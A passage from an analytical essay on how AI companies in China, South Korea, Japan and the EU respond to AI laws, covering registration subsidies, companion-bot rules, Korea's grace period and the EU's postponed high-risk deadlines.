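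| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other agencies |

The most important legal change was replacing the duty to ensure accuracy with a duty to take appropriate measures. Under the first, a provider would break the rule whenever its chatbot stated a falsehood, which all chatbots do, while under the second it does so only by being careless. The retraining deadline would also have been very expensive to meet because large models cost so much to train.

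Zhang reads these changes as a signal to investors, sent through a law, that officials who wanted AI to grow had prevailed over those who wanted tight control. Investors were nervous in the first half of 2023. The economy was slumping, youth unemployment passed 20% in June, and the CAC had moved quickly against chatbots. The final text also added the law on scientific and technological progress to its legal basis and calls on agencies, companies and universities to cooperate in developing AI.

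### Why a law is more believable than a speech

Zhang argues that because Chinese ministries are rivals, a speech by one of them may show only what that ministry wants. A law is harder to produce because it has to survive bargaining among ministries, experts and industry, and she argues that this makes it a better guide to where power lies. She draws on McAdams's account of law as a source of information. The science ministry, the industry ministry and the planning commission all signed the Interim Measures, and Zhang treats them as a counterweight to the CAC. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, likewise notes that the CAC has a less prominent role in the final version than in the draft.

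The signal also reached the officials who would impose the penalties, whose own agency had signed the softer text. Chinese agencies and courts answer to the leadership, so a text that endorses tolerance gives them a reason to be lenient in later cases. This directly lowers p in the decision rule, and a company would be right to take it into account.

But Zhang herself discounts the signal. Many of the AI rules are "interim", and a government that labels a rule temporary has promised little about what it will do in three years. Her reasoning also suggests a further discount, because the Interim Measures are a joint rule of seven agencies, well below a national statute. She holds that a higher-ranking law sends a stronger signal because more powerful people had to agree to it. American trade negotiators pressed China to change its national laws for this reason, since courts and many agencies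 apply those laws and they are harder to reverse.

Another objection concerns the comparison with the draft. If companies expect the CAC to open with demands it does not mean to keep, they will not read much into the retreat, and there is some evidence that they do expect this. In a commentary translated in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large Chinese securities firm, predicted that a later draft rule on AI companions would change significantly before it became final, because the 2023 rules had. Similarly, the first version of a technical standard for generative AI required developers to keep a blacklist of data sources, but later drafts dropped the requirement. Chen is one person outside the AI industry, but the commentary is direct evidence of what someone in compliance expected. Zhang's article has no such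 evidence and infers the views of investors and companies from legal texts and economic conditions.

### What the state enforces

The softer text still requires a service that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC before launch. Zhang calls this the world's first licensing requirement for generative AI. Lawyers she cites describe the assessment as more demanding than earlier ones for online services. Providers must also keep their output in line with "core socialist values".

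Companies had reason to heed the restrictions in the July message as well as its reassurances. In 2018 the authorities had ByteDance's news app Toutiao temporarily removed from Chinese app stores for spreading inappropriate content, and made the company add human oversight to its recommendation software. By February 2023 they had forbidden Tencent and Ant to connect ChatGPT to their platforms. Around the beginning of August 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

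Registration is easy to enforce because the regulator or an app store can check whether a popular chatbot is on the CAC's list. For a well-known product, p is therefore close to 1, whatever ministers say about growth. The risk is lower for a small service with a few hundred users.

Many companies have registered AI models. In January 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* reported that the city had more than 200 registered models, or 30% of the national total, which implies roughly 670 across China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of the national registry, found that state-owned companies had registered too, including China Telecom with five models and the computer maker Inspur with seven. It also notes that developers can submit a model only once it is finished, so a slow review can delay the launch. Several hundred companies have accepted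 that risk. The registry cannot show how many services avoided registration, or what the models do after approval.

### Looser on everything else?

Under the selective-compliance hypothesis, companies would follow the rules on content and registration closely and take less care with the others. Zhang expects the authorities to treat large AI firms leniently on matters other than content. For instance, the Interim Measures forbid infringing intellectual property but don't define what counts as infringement when a company trains a model. Because the duty is unspecified, it is hard to accuse a company of ignoring it, and companies have little reason to spend money on complying.

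On data protection, the security standard let companies train models on customers' conversations by default, provided that users could find the switch to refuse within four clicks. Chen reproduced the switch in Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, and asked readers whether they would agree if the request popped up as they opened the app. Doubao's design was lawful under the standard. ByteDance did only what the text required, on a duty where nothing blocked its launch.

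The best-documented cases come from outside generative AI. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, describe local governments that postpone, relax or reinterpret rules to attract important AI firms. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although no national law settled who was liable for a crash. Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian and public attention turned to safety procedures and insurance. Meituan began delivering food by drone in Shenzhen in 2021 but received formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. Cheng and Lim write that, in return for this tolerance, companies offer investment, "symbolic compliance" and visible loyalty to state priorities.

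These companies were operating with local permission, so the cases are better evidence of selective enforcement than of disobedience. Cheng and Lim draw on contracts, policy documents and press reports, and say that they do not aim to measure outcomes. They do cite one quantitative study, in which Hanming Fang and co-authors examined 6,541 yearly company records from 2007 to 2018 and found that firms spent more on entertainment and donations when a new local leader took office. Companies would hardly do this if they thought the written rules alone decided how officials would treat them.

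Anyone can check that the big chatbots are registered, but no study has measured how well the same companies follow the duties on privacy, copyright or discrimination. Given their incentives, the companies probably follow these duties less strictly than the registration requirement, but this is still a prediction.

### Paying companies to register

Many local governments pay companies to register their AI systems. Chongqing pays 500,000 yuan to a company that registers a generative AI model with the CAC for the first time, under a 2025 notice from the city's economic commission, *重庆市进一步推进软件和信息服务业“满天星”行动计划若干政策*, which runs to the end of 2027. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, pays up to 1 million yuan for the same registration, according to the Chinese industry news site Laoyaoba. The district also pays up to 200,000 yuan for the simpler registration of an algorithm, though a company cannot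 collect both payments in full.

Other cities subsidise buyers of AI models. Shenzhen offers up to 2 million yuan to local businesses that buy generative AI models registered with the CAC, according to the South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen showers AI companies, workers with cash to boost local industry* (2024). Global Times' *China's tech hub Shenzhen releases ‘vouchers’ to support AI research and development* adds that the money covers at most 30% of the model's price. Beijing's "model vouchers" refund up to half of what a company, school or hospital spends on using another firm's model online, or up to 20% of the price of a model installed on its own machines, with a limit of 5 million yuan per company a year. The model must be registered with the CAC, according to the city's instructions for applicants, 北京市经济和信息化局's *模型券奖励政策申报说明*.

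This is conditional support, and it makes q positive for one safety duty. Most Chinese industrial aid seems to carry no safety condition, so registration is an exception. The Chongqing reward is also nearly certain, because a company qualifies by registering, whereas most applicants for a research subsidy can't be sure of getting it.

The customer subsidies probably do more than the bonuses to encourage registration. Suppose a hospital wants to spend 2 million yuan on a model. If Beijing refunds the full 50%, a registered model costs the hospital 1 million, and an unregistered competitor would have to halve its price to match. The subsidies matter most for suppliers that sell only to businesses. The Interim Measures exempt services not offered to the public, so these suppliers may have no legal duty to register. A voucher that works only for registered models gives them a commercial reason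 to do so, which extends the CAC's review to companies that the law exempts.

The bonuses may change less. A company with a public chatbot has to register whether or not Chongqing pays, and 500,000 yuan is small beside the cost of building a large model. Some of the money must go to companies that would have registered anyway. It may still persuade a small developer to register, or to do so in Chongqing instead of a neighbouring city.

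Cheng and Lim call financial support of this kind a tool of regulation, which cities use to draw private companies towards the central government's goals. Registrations suit city officials because, like patents, they are easy to count, and Beijing's January 2026 announcement was headlined with the city's first-place ranking. Under the patent schemes, a city's own officials accepted weak patents, but the national regulator decides whether an AI model passes, so a city that pays for registrations cannot lower the standard itself to get more of them.

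The subsidies reward companies for passing a single review. The schemes in Chongqing and Beijing require a registered model but set no conditions on how it behaves afterwards. Haizhu comes closest to rewarding continued good conduct, because its rent subsidy, worth up to 1 million yuan a year, goes only to firms that operate honestly and have no major safety accidents. The accident condition probably refers to ordinary accidents such as fires as much as to AI failures.

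Not every programme makes registration a condition. Qianhai, a development zone in Shenzhen, announced rewards of 1 million yuan for companies that develop and publicly release an AI model for a particular industry and find more than ten uses for it. The policy, translated as Shenzhen Qianhai Management Bureau's *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone* (2024), does not mention registration, though it excludes companies on official lists of seriously dishonest firms. It also promises to explore "non-prosecution of compliant enterprises", in which the authorities drop a criminal case against a company that can show it has since built a sound compliance system. This lowers the penalty for a past violation but rewards repairing it, so it could make a company that has not yet broken the law either more or less careful to comply.

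### AI Plus and the new duties around it

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on the AI Plus initiative, a plan to put AI into most of the economy and public services. The plan sets a target of more than 70% use of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Like the 2017 AI plan, it creates no legal duties for companies.

The money again came largely from cities. Shanghai had announced its support a month earlier, as part of the same drive. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025) set aside 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing power, 300 million for the use of models and 100 million for training data. Beijing's government reported in January 2026 that the city's main AI firms had served more than 30,000 institutions and that their models answered 746 million requests a day. It is unknown how much of this use the plan caused, because companies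 had strong commercial reasons to adopt AI and no comparable group went without the encouragement.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has also promoted AI. In October 2025 it and the planning commission issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which encourage government offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting. The guidelines also warn offices against adopting models carelessly and tell lower levels to share their superiors' systems. A company selling to government could read them both as an invitation to sell AI and as notice that small county offices should no longer buy their own models.

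New labelling duties took effect at almost the same time as the plan. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video and hidden labels in the files, and platforms have had to check for them. WeChat, Weibo, the video app Douyin and the social network Xiaohongshu introduced labelling functions around that date. Inspectors can see when a label is missing, so companies that comply selectively would be expected to act quickly on this duty. The announcements show that platforms adopted the procedure, but not how much unlabelled material still gets through.

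The CAC had also run a campaign against the misuse of AI from April 2025, targeting tools for face-swapping and voice-cloning without consent, among other things. In June it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. Platforms carried out much of the enforcement by deleting content and closing accounts. The total is the regulator's own and, like those from other enforcement campaigns, does not measure how many offenders returned once inspectors turned to other matters.

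The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a single article that promises both state support for AI research, training data and computing power, and stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. The revision also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the law to 10 million yuan. By Zhang's reasoning, the law should be a more credible signal than the Interim Measures, since it is a national statute and is not labelled interim. But the article is so general that a company could read it as a sign of either promotion or control. Companies prepare for higher fines mostly by changing contracts and internal controls, which outsiders cannot observe, and no study has yet isolated their response.

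### AI companions

Promotion and restriction clash most clearly over chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. The State Council's 2017 plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction. The AI Plus opinions went further and called for faster development of "companion-type" applications (董 and 汪, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*). Four months later, on 27 December 2025, the CAC published draft rules to restrict such applications.

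The draft applied to AI products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether this meant only companions or virtually all chatbots. Companies had a more specific worry about training data, because the draft would bar providers from training their models on users' conversations without separate consent. This would end the default permission hidden behind four clicks. Chen expected AI companies to object collectively, since good training data was already scarce and user conversations are important for improving a model. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, uses the case to argue that Chinese companies push back against their government. He recalls that Alibaba and Tencent earlier refused to give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme.

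The final rules, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026, gave the companies some of what they wanted. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Han Kun, explains that the rules cover only sustained emotional interaction and exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research. The CAC kept the separate consent requirement, though it had retreated on costly duties in 2023, and the lawyers warn that the industry's usual opt-out design may have to change.

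China's rules on AI companions forbid services that encourage self-harm, cultivate emotional dependence or manipulate users into bad decisions. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer children under 14 other kinds of companion. They must respond when a user is in extreme distress and, if life or a large sum of money is at risk, contact a guardian or emergency contact where necessary. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), they must also give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Providers must submit a security assessment when they launch a service, significantly change its technology, or reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The state still encouraged the industry through these rules, which favour companions for the elderly and offer a sandbox, a supervised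 setting where companies can test new products.

The largest companies responded by switching features off. Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao had all let users create characters with a fixed personality, including tutors, assistants and companions. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that Tencent removed the feature in June. On 3 July Doubao told users that its character feature would close on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. A day later Qwen announced that it would disable humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July. Users protested at losing their conversations.

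The decision rule in the first section gave a company two options, to comply or to risk a penalty. A company can also withdraw a feature, which is the cheapest option when the profit from the feature is smaller than both the cost of complying and the expected penalty. Withdrawal is plausible for a general assistant like Doubao, which can remove its companions and keep the rest of its business, but a start-up that sells only companionship would have to close.

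The companies also removed tutors and work assistants, which the rules did not cover. A provider with a huge number of user-made characters cannot easily tell which ones will console a lonely person every night, so removing them all may have been simpler. A separate regulatory development on AI agents in the same month, which Zhao lists in *China's new AI rules*, may also have played a part. Doubao cited only "product function adjustments", so the link with the companion rules is inferred from the timing and from similar decisions by its two rivals.

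This is still fairly strong evidence against the idea that promotion always weakens compliance. The State Council, China's highest administrative body, had explicitly asked for companion apps, and within eleven months three of the country's best-known AI products had withdrawn features that might count as companions. The State Council's request did not name a product or offer any particular company a reward, whereas the CAC's rule had a fixed date, 15 July, when anyone with a phone could check whether Doubao had complied. Like the operators of the European websites in May 2018, the companies behind Doubao and Qwen waited until the last two weeks to act, though they had known the final text for nearly three months.

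### A promise of more law

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, the news outlet ifeng reported. One month is too short for companies to have changed much in response, and they have no draft to lobby against.

Companies can learn something from which agency made the promise. In Zhang's account of 2023, the planning commission was one of the agencies that held back the CAC's stricter proposals. Companies would have learned nothing new from a promise of safety standards by the CAC. A government that intends to stay lenient is less likely to make the same promise through an agency whose main task is growth, so the planning commission's promise should raise a careful company's estimate of h by more. Companies will need to revise that estimate when the draft appears,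 and again when they can compare the draft with the final text.

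## South Korea and Japan: promotion and safety in one statute

China's revised Cybersecurity Law promises support for AI and stricter supervision in a single article. South Korea and Japan each have a whole statute that does both, though Japan's has no fines. In South Korea, the same ministry supports the industry, writes the safety rules and imposes the fines, so its statements about growth are better evidence of how it will enforce the rules than a speech by an unrelated ministry.

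### What the Korean Act requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 with support from the ruling and opposition parties, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purpose clause names both human rights and national competitiveness, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's article list (2026), 17 articles cover developing the technology and the industry, including help for start-ups, data centres and buyers of AI products, and six cover companies' duties and related procedures. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes the Act as the first to combine strategy, promotion and regulation,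 and warns that the Act's broad definitions could undermine the promotion.

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) fills in the details of the act. Companies that offer generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI. They must also label generative AI output, and use a clearer label when it could pass for real.

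High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as medical devices, hiring, loan decisions and school assessment. Providers of these systems need a risk management plan, a way of explaining results, protection for users and a named human supervisor, and must keep the records for five years. A company unsure whether its system counts can ask the ministry, which normally answers within 30 days but can take 30 more. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, have separate safety duties.

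The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 21,000 dollars. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* contrasts this with the EU's much higher penalties. A company can be fined for failing to tell users about the AI. The law firm Cooley's guide *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists failing to appoint a required local representative, refusing an inspection and violating a corrective order as grounds for a fine. According to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, the ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. For most of the high-impact duties, a company is fined only if it ignores such an order.

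Suppose a start-up would have to pay one employee 80 million won a year to handle the Act. A fine of 30 million won would be cheaper than complying, even if the fine were certain. But if obeying an order meant pausing the service, at a cost of 1 billion won, a 10% chance of an order would cost the company 100 million won on average. That is more than the cost of complying, so the orders are a stronger threat than the fine.

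### The grace period

The ministry announced the grace period and the draft decree in the same November 2025 press release, saying it had "focused on promoting rather than regulating". It promised at least one year without fines so that companies could prepare, and a budget to help them pay for certification and impact assessments. In December, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry had rejected calls from some in industry to suspend the duties themselves but had promised flexible enforcement.

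The final version of the grace period covers investigations as well as fines, according to a ministry statement summarised in MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The Korean law firm Shin & Kim says that it also covers corrective orders. The ministry will investigate only in extreme cases, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology newspaper. For most companies, then, fines, investigations and corrective orders are all on hold.

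The government also continued to promote AI. Its AI Action Plan of February 2026 aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and includes regulatory reform among its twelve strategic areas. New rules on public purchasing followed in July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a system for confirming which AI products public buyers should consider first. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook, 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, notes that this procedure is separate from the one for confirming high-impact status. The government seems to have passed up a chance to support the safety duties by attaching conditions to its own purchases.

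### How Korean companies prepared

Startup Alliance, which supports Korean start-ups, published a survey of 101 AI start-ups on 3 December 2025, seven weeks before the Act took effect. According to Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*, only 2% had a response plan and were preparing. 48.5% did not know the details and had not prepared, and another 48.5% knew about the law but had taken insufficient measures. The survey records companies' own accounts, but it covers only start-ups, which have fewer lawyers than large companies. Startup Alliance also lobbies for start-ups, so it has a reason to publicise their difficulties.

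The survey also asked which provisions were most restrictive. Certification of safety and reliability came first (27.7%), followed by dataset transparency (23.8%), the designation of high-risk AI (17.8%) and the labelling of generative output (15.8%). The Act's article on certification concerns state support for it, so some respondents seem to have feared a duty that the Act does not impose. This fits the finding that almost half did not know the details.

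Companies most often blamed unclear rules. They did not know how far the duty to notify extended, what counted as generative AI or which systems were high-impact. The ministry was partly responsible because it published the draft decree late. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, it had planned to publish the draft by the end of June 2025 but released it only on 8 September. Companies that wanted to prepare early therefore had little to work from for most of the year.

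The confusion continued after the launch. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reported that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency duties. In November 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported on a forum where the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that a bank screening loan applicants with its own AI could argue that the Act does not cover it because it provides loans, not AI. Applicants might then never learn that software had assessed them, although the Act lists loan assessment among the high-impact uses. Kang said that the Act should rule out this argument, not that it exempts such banks.

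The burden of compliance mattered too, especially for small companies. Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* describes a start-up's only policy employee, whose other work had almost stopped because of 420 pages of rules and guidelines. That employee thought the company was better off than the many that had nobody to do the job. But this burden is hard to separate from the problem of unclear rules, because much of the work is finding out what the rules mean.

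The published survey results do not include expecting no punishment among companies' reasons. That is weak evidence that they were worried about fines, since the survey asked about burdens, and few managers would tell a lobby group that they were counting on not being caught. Later lobbying is more informative. The newspaper Busan Ilbo reported that in October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes to the Act and complained that AI for internal use faced the same rules as AI for customers. Large companies would have little reason to lobby for changes if they thought the ministry would never enforce the rules. Kang also said that companies were considering a voluntary "medium-risk" category for services outside the high-impact definition that could still harm consumers.

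### Guidance without fines in Japan

Japan's AI Act dates from June 2025. Its official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles covering general provisions, basic measures, a national AI plan and a headquarters to direct the policy. It has no chapter on penalties. The prime minister heads the headquarters and every cabinet minister belongs to it, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025. The July 2026 revision, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), has a section on AI governance followed by one on building an AI-powered society.

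Companies' main duty is to cooperate with government measures. The same article encourages them to actively use AI, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. If a company fails to cooperate, the government can investigate, give it guidance and advice, and publish information about the case. It cannot fine the company or close its service under this Act, so a company that ignores the advice mainly risks damage to its reputation and any penalties under other laws.

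The two American studies of publicised punishment suggest that the threat of official criticism is limited. The press releases that improved workplace safety announced large fines, and sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect on paper mills. A Japanese bank or carmaker that values its reputation and deals with several ministries has more to lose from such criticism than an obscure app developer.

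Guidelines can also matter in court. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) says that following the government's soft-law guidelines may reduce scrutiny of a company's directors if AI causes harm. A director who had ignored the guidelines would find it harder to argue that they had taken care.

The clearest public test in 2026 involved X, Elon Musk's social network, whose AI service Grok had produced sexual deepfakes. *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (Kwaak, 2026) reported that in January Japan gave X its sternest warning yet and threatened "all possible measures". This suggests that milder warnings had not settled the matter. The heaviest sanction under Japan's AI Act is publicity, so the threat must have relied on other laws or on the government's wider influence. Other governments were also reacting to the images, so any change X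 made would be poor evidence that Japanese guidance works by itself.

The survey evidence on ordinary companies comes from a favourable sample. In October and November 2025, Japan's communications ministry asked companies whether they knew and used its AI business guidelines, and it published the results in February 2026. The ministry recruited the companies through five associations, one of them dedicated to AI governance. Members of such associations probably know the guidelines better than most companies do, and a company that reports using the guidelines may have changed little.

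### What a company should expect if it does nothing

A company that ignored its country's AI law in 2026 would have faced similar consequences in South Korea and Japan, but the later consequences could differ.

| Situation | South Korea, during the grace period | South Korea, afterwards | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody complains and nothing goes wrong | Nothing | Small chance of an investigation | Nothing |
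| The AI causes serious harm | Investigation, possibly an order or fine | Investigation, order or fine | Guidance, advice, possibly publicity |
| The company defies the ministry | Fine of up to 30 million won in exceptional cases | Fine of up to 30 million won | Possibly publicity |

A victim in either country might also sue. A Korean company that did nothing would have broken a legal duty, which could help the victim's case, but the Act contains little on compensation. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, raised this gap at the same forum as Kang.

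How much enforcement the Korean company expects should therefore depend mostly on the date. The grace period cannot end before 22 January 2027. A company that has done nothing by then will need to list its AI systems, assess each one and possibly wait 60 days for the ministry's opinion. The Japanese company has no comparable date to prepare for. It has reason to do more only if it fears lawsuits, cares about its reputation or expects parliament to add penalties.

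### Does a grace period teach companies or delay them?

Supporters of a grace period, including the ministry in 2025, argue that companies learn faster when asking a question cannot lead to a fine. MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026) reports that the desk keeps consultations confidential, so a company can describe a doubtful product without prompting an inspection. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has presented the guidance-first year as a model for other countries. AWS sells to the companies that the Act regulates, so it benefits from light enforcement.

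The help-desk figures give this argument some support. Companies did ask questions, although they sent fewer than two online enquiries a day. Lawmakers have also had time to find faults in the law. Members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would exempt simple edits such as colour correction from labelling, while others would add controls on AI agents and high-risk models. If the regulator had begun with fines, it would have punished some companies under wording that parliament may soon change.

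Critics argue that the grace period teaches companies to wait. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that give the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also interprets the renaming of the government's National AI Committee as the National AI Strategy Committee as a shift from oversight to growth. An editorial in Financial News (2026), a Korean business newspaper, presents the grace period as a response to industry discontent. If companies see it the same way, they have learned that they can win concessions by complaining.

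Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that time alone does not make companies prepare. The Dutch chamber of commerce (KVK) surveyed businesses for *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* after the EU's AI Act had entered into force in 2024. Half did not know the law, and only 2 to 3% were actively preparing. Among firms with ten or more employees, 44% expected it to affect them, but hardly any had acted.

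Waiting can also be sensible for a company that expects strict enforcement. Suppose it would cost a bank 100 million won to build a system that explains its AI's loan decisions, and the bank sees a 30% chance that parliament will exempt AI for internal use. If it builds now, the money would be wasted if the exemption passes, so its expected loss is 30 million won. Waiting costs nothing during the grace period, provided the bank can build the system before penalties begin. Both the unclear rules and the grace period therefore lead the bank to wait, but a survey that asked for its reason would record only the unclear rules.

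The end date of a grace period matters more than its length. European websites facing the GDPR and Chinese chatbot companies facing the companion rules waited until just before the deadline, but they acted because they knew when the rules would apply. Korea's grace period of "at least one year" gives companies no such date, so even those that intend to comply can't tell when they must be ready.

The legal text may not be settled by January either. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee decided to revise the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. If the ministry extends the grace period until the revisions are finished, companies will have to judge whether it is waiting for clearer rules or avoiding enforcement. An extension with a fixed end date, along with an answer for banks like Kang's, would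 suggest that it is waiting for clearer rules. Another open-ended extension would be a reason to expect fewer fines, whereas the absence of fines in 2026 was not.

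## The EU AI Act: a competitiveness programme and postponed deadlines

South Korea kept its duties in force and held back the penalties, whereas the European Union postponed the duties themselves. The AI Act's duties were due to apply to developers and users of high-risk AI from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed most of them until December 2027 or August 2028. In the same week, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models, so companies saw one part of the law delayed while another became enforceable.

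High-risk systems fall into two groups. Stand-alone systems help make decisions about people, for example by sorting job applicants, scoring exams or judging loan applications. The rest are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

### Competitiveness and the binding Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. A month later Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness that the European Commission had requested. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) cites it for the view that accumulated rules had sometimes harmed competitiveness. EU heads of government called for simpler rules in March, June and October 2025, and in October they asked specifically for proposals on digital law. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that Poland and Cyprus made simplification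 a priority when they chaired the Council, where member states vote on laws.

The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 promotes investment in AI, and the AI Factories give developers access to public supercomputers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the binding law as part of the same package as both. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has argued that regulation builds the trust innovation depends on.

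How much a company can learn from the Commission's enthusiasm for growth depends on who supervises the company. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is a department of the Commission, so that enthusiasm is some evidence about the regulator. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and a speech in Brussels is little evidence of how strict they will be. But the Commission also proposes changes to the law, so it can start a process that removes a duty before any authority has to decide whether to enforce it.

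### From proposal to regulation

In October 2025 the industry group EAIF (2025) asked for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months. The Commission's proposal, published on 19 November, set no fixed start date for the high-risk duties. According to PwC's *EU's Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain*, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after the Commission decided that technical standards and guidance were ready, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest.

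Companies wanted the deadlines postponed but disliked the uncertainty about the new dates. Two days after the proposal, SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that this uncertainty could complicate matters. In February 2026 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE said in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the need for a delay was widely acknowledged. The following month the KI Bundesverband's *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) welcomed the package but objected that companies could not plan around a date that depended on a future decision.

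Mondaq reports that negotiators had hoped to agree in late April but disagreed over regulated products. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July. The date in law had therefore differed from the Commission's proposed date for eight months.

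The final text dropped the trigger and made the latest possible date the actual one.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight harmful practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI, labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
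| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Lawmakers also softened some duties permanently. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it to a sufficient level. Smaller companies got simpler rules on quality management. The KI Bundesverband cites a Commission projection that the package will save up to €5 billion by 2029.

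### What companies did

The surveys of readiness come from firms with something to sell, and no firm asked the same companies before and after the postponement.

In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, Deloitte Legal Germany, which sells legal advice, surveyed 500 people who make decisions about AI. Forkast reports that 53.8% had taken no measures to comply. The Dutch chamber of commerce found less preparation among ordinary businesses, but Deloitte had chosen people who already worked with AI.

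By April 2026 the original deadline was four months away, and the proposal to postpone it was five months old. A report that month by Vision Compliance, whose name suggests that it sells compliance services, found 78% of enterprises unprepared, according to *EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026* (Mills, 2026). The article wrongly states that the high-risk duties began that August, so the figure deserves little weight. Even if the figure is right, it does not distinguish companies that were counting on the delay from those that had never started preparing.

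Ethisphere, which sells benchmarking to ethics and compliance departments, surveyed 134 mostly large organisations in June and July 2026, while the delay was passing into law. It asked about the AI that these departments use themselves, some of which probably counts as high-risk because it monitors employees or informs disciplinary decisions. While 85% had a written AI policy, only 32% monitored or audited the use of AI tools and 15% required staff to document work done with AI. Only 11% felt very prepared to answer a regulator's questions. The gap between policies and checks is consistent with symbolic compliance, although departments that adopted AI recently may not have set up checks yet.

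Only 2% blamed regulatory uncertainty for holding back responsible use of AI, and Ethisphere concludes from this that compliance teams are not waiting for the EU. But the question was about obstacles to adopting AI, and a company that has put off its legal preparations could still name inaccurate output as its main obstacle.

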